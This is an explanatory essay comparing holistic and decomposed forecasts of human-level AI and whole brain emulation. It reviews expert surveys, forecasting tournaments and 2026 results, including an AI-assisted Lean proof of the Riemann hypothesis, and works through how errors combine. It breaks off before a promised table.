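# Decomposed and holistic forecasts of AI and whole brain emulation, and how reliable each is

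## The two kinds of forecast and the claim that parts beat wholes

Technology forecasters estimate when a new technology will arrive, or how likely it is to arrive by a given date, in two broad ways. A holistic forecast is a single overall judgement, either a date or a probability, made without combining estimates of anything smaller. A decomposed forecast combines separate estimates of the parts of the problem by a stated rule, such as adding durations, multiplying probabilities or taking the latest of several dates. People have made both kinds of forecast for human-level AI and for whole brain emulation, and they disagree about which kind deserves more trust.

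A kitchen renovation shows the difference between holistic and decomposed forecasts. A builder who estimates that the whole job will take about ten weeks is making a holistic forecast. For a decomposed forecast, the builder estimates each part: two weeks to strip the room, three for pipes and wiring, six for the new cabinets to arrive, and two to fit them. The cabinets can be on order while the room is stripped and the pipes and wiring are done, so the builder takes the longer of five weeks and six, then adds two, which makes eight. Adding all four numbers would give thirteen, so the rule for combining the estimates matters as much as the estimates. The decomposed forecast still involves plenty of guesswork, both in the four estimates and in the rule.

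The pipes and wiring are a stage, a part that someone must complete before the whole can exist. Forecasters also use pathways, which are alternative routes, any one of which would be enough (cabinets from the factory, or second-hand ones from a neighbour). Scenarios describe a course of events, and forecasters use them either as a condition ("if the factory closes, then...") or as an aid to judgement.

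Reliability means accuracy, calibration and consistency taken together. Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens. A builder who said a job would take eight weeks and took nine was off by a week. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen, so measuring it takes many forecasts. If a builder is well calibrated, about 70% of the jobs given a 70% chance of finishing on time will do so. Consistency is how similar the answers are when someone asks the same builder again, asks a similar builder, or rewords the question. It is the easiest of the three to measure but the least reassuring, since a builder can give the same wrong answer every time.

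Human-level AI is AI that matches people across cognitive work, though surveys and models define it differently. Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular brain from a detailed scan; Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known roadmap in 2008. When people made the classic forecasts of these technologies, nobody could measure their accuracy, because neither technology existed and the predicted dates were often decades away. Calibration was even harder to measure, because each technology arrives only once. If someone gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2045, neither outcome would show that the estimate was wrong. At the time, people could measure only the forecasts' consistency, so anyone deciding which ones to believe had to judge the methods behind them.

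### The argument from the kind of task

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to do that. Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. They used "AI" to mean a machine with "human-comparable cognitive performance".

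They started from the observation that AI forecasts can hardly avoid expert judgement, even when they seem to rest on data alone. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the long-run exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to the year when computers match the brain in operations per second, and names that as the year of human-level AI. Extending a measured trend like this is called trend extrapolation. The curve may be sound, but the forecast still depends on an expert's judgement that raw computing speed is what matters.

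To judge how good experts' forecasts are likely to be, Armstrong and Sotala turned to psychological research on expertise, which had found that performance depends mostly on the nature of the task. They used a list of task features that goes back to a 1992 paper by the psychologist James Shanteau. The list is given below in slightly plainer words.

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
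|---|---|
| what they judge holds still | what they judge keeps changing |
| the decision is about things | the decision is about behaviour |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree on it |
| the problem is more predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
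| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem comes apart into smaller ones | the problem does not come apart |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Some rows are hard to apply. Armstrong and Sotala wondered, for example, whether a forecast of human-level AI is about a thing or about behaviour. They found only one row that clearly favours people who put dates on AI, the one about errors, since nobody expects such dates to be exact. Most of the others count against them, because human-level AI has never existed, the task is close to unique, and the experts disagree.

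The row they stressed most is feedback, or outcome feedback in full: learning whether earlier forecasts came true. A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain on Monday knows by Tuesday what happened, and does this hundreds of times a year. Where feedback is missing or late, expert performance falls steeply. Most people who forecast human-level AI get none at all, which leaves them with what Armstrong and Sotala called "untested impressions". (The 95 dated predictions they went on to analyse gave them no reason to think better of the experts.)

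Based on the table, they advised experts with a bad task to try to move it towards the left-hand column by breaking the problem down as far as it will go and practising on related questions that do give feedback. They also noted that in some fields simple formulas beat the experts, even when the formula is little more than the experts' own criteria applied mechanically. A forecaster who presents a model should therefore get more credit than one who presents a feeling. Two years later, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) combined the two points into the claim that parts beat wholes, concluding that the best predictions are probably those "coming from well decomposed models".

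Few forecasters had followed the advice. Armstrong and Sotala found that some built models or made interim predictions, but a "surprisingly large number" did neither.

### Grind and insight

Even a well-built model can model the wrong thing. Armstrong and Sotala tested for this by asking whether an achievement needs only grind, meaning hard work and money that people can confidently expect to be enough, or needs insight, meaning new ideas that nobody has had yet.

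They thought people predict grind fairly well. Project managers often estimate a project's length decently if they are not directly involved in it. Video games tend to come out late, but seldom absurdly late, even though making them takes a lot of creative work. Moore's law was their extreme case, because so many engineers work on so many different problems that their successes and failures average out into a smooth curve. The proviso about direct involvement deserves more attention than they gave it, because many people who forecast AI also work on it.

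Armstrong and Sotala gave two examples of problems that need insight. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the other was whether P equals NP, roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved, and Armstrong and Sotala thought any estimate would need far wider error bars than an estimate of grind. They thought AI was in a worse position than mathematics in one respect, because the Riemann hypothesis was precisely stated and lacked only a proof, whereas nobody knew which insights AI required. The position would be better if any of several insights could lead to AI on its own, but they wanted good grounds before assuming that.

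Forecasts of grind are not always better. They are credible only if the forecaster has shown that grind is enough. The many forecasts of the form "computers will match the brain, and then we will have AI" usually lack that argument. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that forecasts of whole brain emulation were among the few that included a convincing one. They also credited emulation forecasts with testable predictions along the way, whereas most AI forecasts offered nothing to check.

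Whole brain emulation copies a brain that already works, so in principle its builders could succeed without a theory of intelligence, given good enough scanners and computers. Its stages are also laid out in advance, while human-level AI in general has no agreed list of stages. If this is right, a decomposed forecast of emulation should be more trustworthy than any forecast of AI.

### Weak points in the argument

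The table records that experts do well on tasks where problems can be broken into smaller ones, and also where tasks repeat, feedback is available and decision aids are common. These features probably often occur together. An accountant's work has most of them, and the table gives no way to tell how much of an accountant's success is due to any one. Testing whether splitting a question improves the answer would require putting the same question to similar people, whole to one group and in parts to another, and comparing both sets of answers with the truth. The table is not based on such a comparison.

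The claim that parts beat wholes also conflates whether a problem can be decomposed with whether a forecaster has decomposed it. Anyone can write down six stages for human-level AI, but listing them does not mean the problem divides that way, and the list may omit the stage that turns out to matter. Awkwardly for the claim, Armstrong and colleagues themselves describe the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, as both well decomposed and very wrong.

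Splitting a forecast into parts could help most by giving the forecaster feedback, but it does so only when a part comes true or fails long before the whole. A forecast of brain emulation might include a date for scanning the whole brain of some small animal, and that date will pass years before anyone emulates a person. Many other parts are no easier to check than the whole, and splitting the problem into those replaces one untested impression with several. For example, nobody will know how many new ideas human-level AI still needs until it exists.

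The evidence on formulas has a similar limit. Armstrong and Sotala relied on a review by the psychologist William Grove and colleagues, which compared formulas with clinicians and other judges of people. Those tasks are repeated, sometimes with hundreds of patients, so researchers can use the outcomes to check whether the formula predicts better. A technology that arrives only once doesn't provide a series of cases for fitting or testing a formula. The finding may also apply to forecasts that span decades, but assuming so goes well beyond the evidence.

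Brain emulation is the one case where the argument clearly favours a particular set of forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala stated this conclusion in one sentence in 2012 and promised the analysis in a later paper. Their 2014 paper repeats the sentence almost word for word but omits the promise. Its five case studies are the Dartmouth proposal, Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI, John Searle's Chinese Room argument, Ray Kurzweil's predictions and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives of AI systems, and none is about emulation. The conclusion may still be correct, but the sentence gives no argument that a reader who doubts emulation is mostly grind could examine.

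### What the Riemann hypothesis did to the distinction

The Riemann hypothesis was the standard example of an insight whose date nobody could predict. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof a day later, after dozens of them had compiled the code.

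The forecasts had been far off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the expected date on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was about 2035 just before the announcement and had still been in the 2040s in July. Many users don't update their old forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though Mowshowitz thinks it was nowhere near 2026. Claude's failed attempt in August did not improve the forecasts either. Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and had instead produced a result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that month judged the hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week earlier. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI solutions to open problems, but Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann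 hypothesis fallen?*, still called the November proof "a huge surprise".

So Armstrong and Sotala were right that insight is hard to predict, and right to ask for wide error bars. Some forecasters did use them. The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. It requires more than Alpöge and Claude delivered, since the AI must work alone and the proof must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% probability of a date before 2030 and a 25% probability of one after August 2045. Such a wide spread fairly reflects the uncertainty, but one event can neither confirm nor refute it, and it is not much use to anyone who has to plan.

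The proof supports the other half of the distinction less well. Armstrong and colleagues defined insight problems as those that hard work alone cannot solve. The proof did need new ideas, one of which Alpöge describes as shocking, but a new sort of hard work helped to produce them. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that by November 25 another group had used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines as about 76,000. Whether a problem calls for grind or insight seems to depend partly on the tools available. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the difference is one of degree, but they did not consider that a problem's place on that scale might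 change while people were making forecasts about it.

The move towards grind did not make the date of the proof easier to predict either, because a forecaster in 2012 would first have had to forecast AI. Forecasts for their other example, P versus NP, are still unstable. After the announcement, the price on a real-money prediction market for someone settling P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low and the new price was an overreaction.

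If AI can supply new ideas, the need for them is a weaker reason to expect human-level AI late, and the contrast with brain emulation shrinks. But emulation also becomes somewhat less predictable, because AI may speed up its stages by amounts that no one could predict from a project plan. It is uncertain how much of this carries over from mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test". Lean can test a proof within a day or so, but testing whether a scan has captured everything that matters in a neuron requires experiments on living tissue, which can't be rushed.

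## Expert estimates of when human-level AI will arrive

Most of the familiar dates for human-level AI are holistic forecasts. They come from predictions that individuals have published, surveys of large numbers of researchers, or standing panels of experts and trained forecasters who receive new questions every month or so. Each person may have reasoned in steps but gives only the final date or probability, and any arithmetic is done afterwards to pool the answers.

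### Published predictions

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions from a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled the database at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The predictions came in many formats, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "2020 to 2035" would become 2027. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median member's date. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions for AI a little below human level or far above it, because the database held roughly equal numbers of each. Phrases like "within thirty years" took some judgement, since they can mean either a range or a deadline.

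Reducing each prediction to a single year makes the predictions comparable but hides how sure people were. Someone who said "between 2020 and 2100" gets the same year as someone who was certain of 2060.

Of the 95 predictions, 62 came from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs. The experts' dates covered the whole range of possibilities, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. However, 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead each group had looked and found the two graphs almost identical. The graph for the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI looked much the same. They also found little support for a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive around the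 time they expect to die, just in time to save them. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate the author's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of its end.

The preference for 16 to 25 years looks suspicious because the predicted date stays about the same distance away whenever the prediction is made. Someone writing in 1965 names 1985, and someone writing in 1995 names 2015. The similarity to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it sounds, however, because the 15 failures are among the 95 predictions, so the graphs share some of their data. Also, a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had come by then, which excludes anyone who said in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2050. Always predicting AI in about twenty years could also eventually give a correct date. A person who said in 2010 that human-level AI was twenty years away was naming 2030, which does not look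 unreasonable in late 2026.

Disagreement on this scale is direct evidence of inconsistency, because similar people were answering roughly the same question, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy. If one expert says 2030 and another says 2080, their errors add up to at least 50 years whatever the true date is, so on average they are wrong by at least 25. But one could be exactly right and the other off by 50 years, or both could be off by 25, and the gap doesn't show which. Agreement would be no better as a test of accuracy, since experts who all said 2030 could all be wrong by a century. The database is therefore a good reason to distrust a randomly chosen expert, but it doesn't measure any particular expert's error.

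The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed also mix holistic judgements with more structured forecasts. The pair named a few forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil and the economist Robin Hanson, who had built models or broken the problem into parts. Too few of the predicted dates had passed for anyone to compare the two groups' accuracy.

### Surveys of AI researchers

People who publish a date for human-level AI have usually chosen to do so, perhaps because they have something striking to say. A survey partly avoids this selection bias by putting the same question to everyone on a list. Müller and Bostrom carried out an early survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and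 a 90% chance by 2075.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys, asking very similar questions since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences. It defines human-level AI in two ways and asks different respondents about each. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption.

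| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of all tasks | Even chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates come from averaged forecasts, so they may differ from the median expert's answer. In 2023, for example, 1,714 people answered the question about all tasks, each giving three combinations of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The same average reached 10% in 2027, so the group gave some chance to human-level AI arriving very soon, even though its 50% date was in the late 2040s.

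The forecast date for AI being able to do all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38. In 2023 it fell to 24. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so some of that drop was probably a sensible response to news, and it would be unfair to count all of it as inconsistency. The organisers also recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, so they surveyed a slightly different population.

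*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do. The organisers of the 2023 survey checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But they could compare only what they already knew about the non-respondents, which did not include the dates those people would have given.

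### What the wording does

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question in its surveys. In the fixed-probabilities framing, people name the year by which they expect a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of human-level AI. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it will arrive by a stated year. On average, people asked for probabilities gave answers that implied later dates than people asked for years. If people had a settled forecast in mind, both framings would produce the same one.

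Asking people for years instead of probabilities doesn't always produce significantly earlier forecasts. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey in which AI researchers and members of the public forecast when AI systems would have subjective experience. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two question forms, though the researchers' medians were still earlier when they were asked for years. Researchers asked for years gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance. Those asked for probabilities gave medians of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in about 2071. People asked for years also couldn't answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier.

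The choice between tasks and occupations affects the forecast far more. On the natural reading, an occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. The date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. By comparison, seven years of AI progress, from 2016 to 2023, brought the date for all tasks forward by only 14 years.

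Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held much the same views, and most of the gap must come from differences between the questions.

Before giving a date for all occupations, people gave dates for several particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, whereas people asked about all tasks went straight to that question. The occupations question was therefore partly decomposed, because respondents had just thought about some of the parts. It was still a holistic forecast by the usual test, because nobody calculated the final date from the earlier ones. A properly decomposed version would need a date for every occupation, or at least the hardest ones, and then take the latest.

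The surveys don't show why people gave later dates when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks. Thinking about parts may push dates later, because a surgeon's job and the reasons a machine might fail at it are easier to picture than "every task". But the questions also differed in other ways. Only people who got the tasks version were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have taken "task" to mean something small and self-contained, and thought of a job as what is left when all the small things are done. Even if thinking about the parts did cause the later dates, that wouldn't show whether 2047 or 2116 was nearer the truth.

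AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, addresses this problem by combining the answers to the two versions and reporting a range instead of a single date. On that basis, the surveyed researchers put a 20% chance on full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range represents their beliefs more fairly than either median, but averaging two answers that cannot both be right does not make the result accurate. The range also spans 55 years and still leaves a 40% chance that the date falls outside it, which suggests that the researchers don't know when full automation will become feasible.

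### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI, but the people who make these forecasts have also made predictions on many smaller questions about AI, and some of those predictions can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, has run two large projects of this kind.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts on particular risks and the rest superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had come due. Three of those on AI concerned benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics),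 MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
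| its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had assigned a probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off despite their better general forecasting record. The same advances in language models produced all four results, so the errors were not independent. Anyone who misjudged those advances would have missed every question.

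A general reluctance to expect change doesn't explain this, because the same forecasters expected too much progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

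Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but even the median did no better than trend extrapolation. The questions happened to favor these rules somewhat, since many were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Pooling cancels only errors that point in different directions, and on AI benchmarks most people's errors pointed the same way.

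The institute's other project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has surveyed AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public since 2025. Its early forecasts soon became outdated. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the benchmark's hard problems in 2026 and 33% by 2030. AI reached 33% soon after the survey, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) notes that it was at 53% by the end of 2025.

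Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and sits on the panel, checked his own and other people's forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panellists expected. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

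Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Steady progress can double a low score at regular intervals, so a model that has gone from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20% in the same time, where he would have expected about 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. He could learn from the outcomes in less than a year because the questions resolved quickly.

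Comparisons like Todd's can exaggerate how much people underestimated AI. He was writing in October 2026 about several forecasts for the end of that year. He could already see that some were too low, but a forecast that was too high would still have looked possible. The Olympiad question has a similar bias, because a question about when something will happen can be settled early only if it happens early. The tournament's benchmark questions had fixed dates and don't have this problem, so the finding that people underestimated AI still holds, though the underestimate may be smaller than a list of beaten forecasts suggests.

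Some forecasts have also been too high. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 out of 111 that had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. They scored well below Metaculus's average for questions of the same type (0.70 against 2.17, on a scale where a forecaster who knew nothing would score about zero). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a contest in which 413 entrants forecast progress during 2025. Jonas Vollmer of that group came tenth, but he did worst on a software benchmark where progress was slower than he had predicted. Two of his colleagues also overestimated progress, on a benchmark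 of AI research tasks.

It is debatable how relevant this is to dates for human-level AI. Most of the scored questions covered three years or less, and most were about tests. AI Impacts defines human-level AI in terms of work, and Todd points out that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100, so it did not indicate which camp to trust on the long-range questions.

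One long-range forecast about mathematics has already proved far too late. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers took part in another survey in the AI Impacts series. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by December 2027 at only 7%.

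In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Counting substantial help makes this an easier target than solving a problem alone. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of about 81% or more, and another quarter gave about 30% or less. Across the panel's questions, disagreement between experts made up about half of the total spread in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. A reader who consults only one expert therefore misses much of the uncertainty, even if that expert is honest about their own.

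### Estimates in 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the latest dates for human-level AI from a panel of experts and superforecasters, given between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defines human-level AI as commercially available AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster's date was 2047.

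Those dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050, so a headline of "experts say 2050" overstates their confidence. The overall chance does not reach 50% until the later 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

To have a way of settling the question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that such AI exists. Their answers are therefore forecasts of the panel's opinion, and the panel could reach that opinion before or after such AI exists. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel's first results, presented a forecast of what panellists would later say as a plain probability. The institute corrected the wording after readers noticed.

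The same round of questions provides rare evidence of how consistent individual forecasters are. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 means a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, which is reasonably consistent, although one level is the difference between electricity and agriculture.

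AI nearly reached one of the round's forecasts while the survey was still open. The forecast concerned a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tracks how long a software task AI can complete, judged by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the record for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

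The panel also gave its dates before the autumn's mathematical results, and some experts now give much earlier ones. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human level, may arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up AI research. These are again published predictions, from people a journalist chose to quote, and "may arrive" is compatible with a low probability. They are at least easy to check, as is one of the tournament's remaining questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

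## How errors in the parts add up in the whole

A decomposed forecast replaces one guess with several, and each guess has its own error. The rule that combines the guesses also combines their errors. Arithmetic can therefore show when the result should be more accurate than a direct guess, even for a technology nobody has built, though it can't show how large the errors are.

### When splitting should help

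*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives three conditions for decomposition to help. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, who studied forecasting methods, not Stuart Armstrong.) The whole should be hard to estimate. The errors in the parts should be proportionally smaller than the error in the whole. And the errors should not have a strong positive correlation, so that someone who guesses too high on one part is not especially likely to guess too high on the rest. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions are better still, because they offset each other.

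Human-level AI and whole brain emulation easily meet the condition that the whole is hard to estimate. It is less clear that their parts are easier, because a narrower question can be less familiar. An AI researcher may have a rough idea of when AI will match people but no idea how many years of work remain on long-term memory. Lawrence and colleagues, in a 2006 review quoted in *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, warn that splitting a question can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when making so many judgements tires people out. MacGregor and Armstrong found a case like this when they asked how many Argentines move to the United States each year. People disagreed about each part as much as about the whole, and splitting the question made their answers worse.

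### Products

Correlated errors distort a forecast most when the forecaster multiplies the parts. If two estimates are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low.

The general rule follows from taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Write each estimate as the true value times an error factor. The error factor of the total is the product of the factors for the parts, so the log-error of the total is the sum of their log-errors. Let each of the k parts have a log-error with standard deviation s, a measure of its typical size, and let every pair of log-errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of a sum (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance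 of each pair. There are k variances of s² and k(k−1)/2 pairs, each with covariance r·s². So:

variance of the total = k·s² + k(k−1)·r·s² = k·s²·(1 + (k−1)·r)

Suppose three parts each have s = 0.5 and a direct estimate has a log-error of 1.0, so each part has half the direct estimate's error on the log scale. The table shows the resulting error in the product. The last column converts each standard deviation into a factor. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates fall within that factor of the truth.

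| Method | Standard deviation of log-error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Three parts, r = 0 | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Three parts, r = 1/6 | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Three parts, r = 0.5 | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| Three parts, r = 1 | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Halving the error in every part brings only a modest gain even when the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1/6 between them removes that gain. With a correlation this weak, the error in one part would account for only about 3% of the variation in the error in another.

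The more parts a forecast is split into, the more accurate each part must be for the combined forecast to match a direct estimate. If the parts' errors are unrelated, each of the k parts must be more accurate than the direct estimate by a factor of √k, which is 1.7 for three parts and 3 for nine. If the parts share all their error, the factor is k.

Nobody can measure r for the parts of human-level AI, because that would require knowing the true values. It is probably well above 1/6 for some of them, given that forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI on one benchmark after another. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest giving different parts to different experts, or looking up values that are already known. Using several experts would keep one person's optimism from affecting every part, but would not remove a mistake most of them share.

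### Sums

Errors in the parts affect the result less when the parts are added than when they are multiplied. Suppose a project has four equally long stages, one after another, and the estimate for each has a typical error of 20%. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel and the total has a typical error of 10%. If all four estimates are 20% too high, the total is also 20% too high, whereas multiplying four quantities that are each 20% too high would give more than double the true value. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* identifies multiplication as especially sensitive to correlated errors.

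In a 1985 analysis of sums, J. Scott Armstrong added the condition that the parts should matter about equally (summarised in Cho 1992, *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*). If one of the four stages takes 85% of the time and the others take 5% each, the typical error of the total falls only from 20% to 17%, even if the stages' errors are unrelated. A forecaster who expects scanning to be most of the work in whole brain emulation therefore gains little by estimating the short stages separately.

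### Latest and earliest dates

Many technology forecasts depend on the latest or earliest of several dates, rather than on a product or sum. If several stages can proceed in parallel and all of them must finish, the technology arrives when the last stage is done. If any one of several pathways is enough, it arrives when the first pathway succeeds.

If a technology requires three independent stages, each with a median completion date of 2050, its own median arrival date is later than 2050 because all three stages must be complete. If each stage has a chance F of being complete by a given year, the chance that all n are complete is Fⁿ. With three stages, each at 50% in 2050, that is 12.5%. The median arrival date is the year when F³ reaches 50%, which requires F to be about 79%. If each stage's completion date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, F reaches 79%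 about eight years after the stage median, in 2058.

For pathways, only one needs to succeed. The chance that at least one of n has succeeded by a given year is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ, where F is the chance for each. With two pathways, this is 75% in 2050, and it passes 50% near 2045, when F is about 29%. The next table extends both calculations, keeping the median of 2050 and the standard deviation of 10 years for every part.

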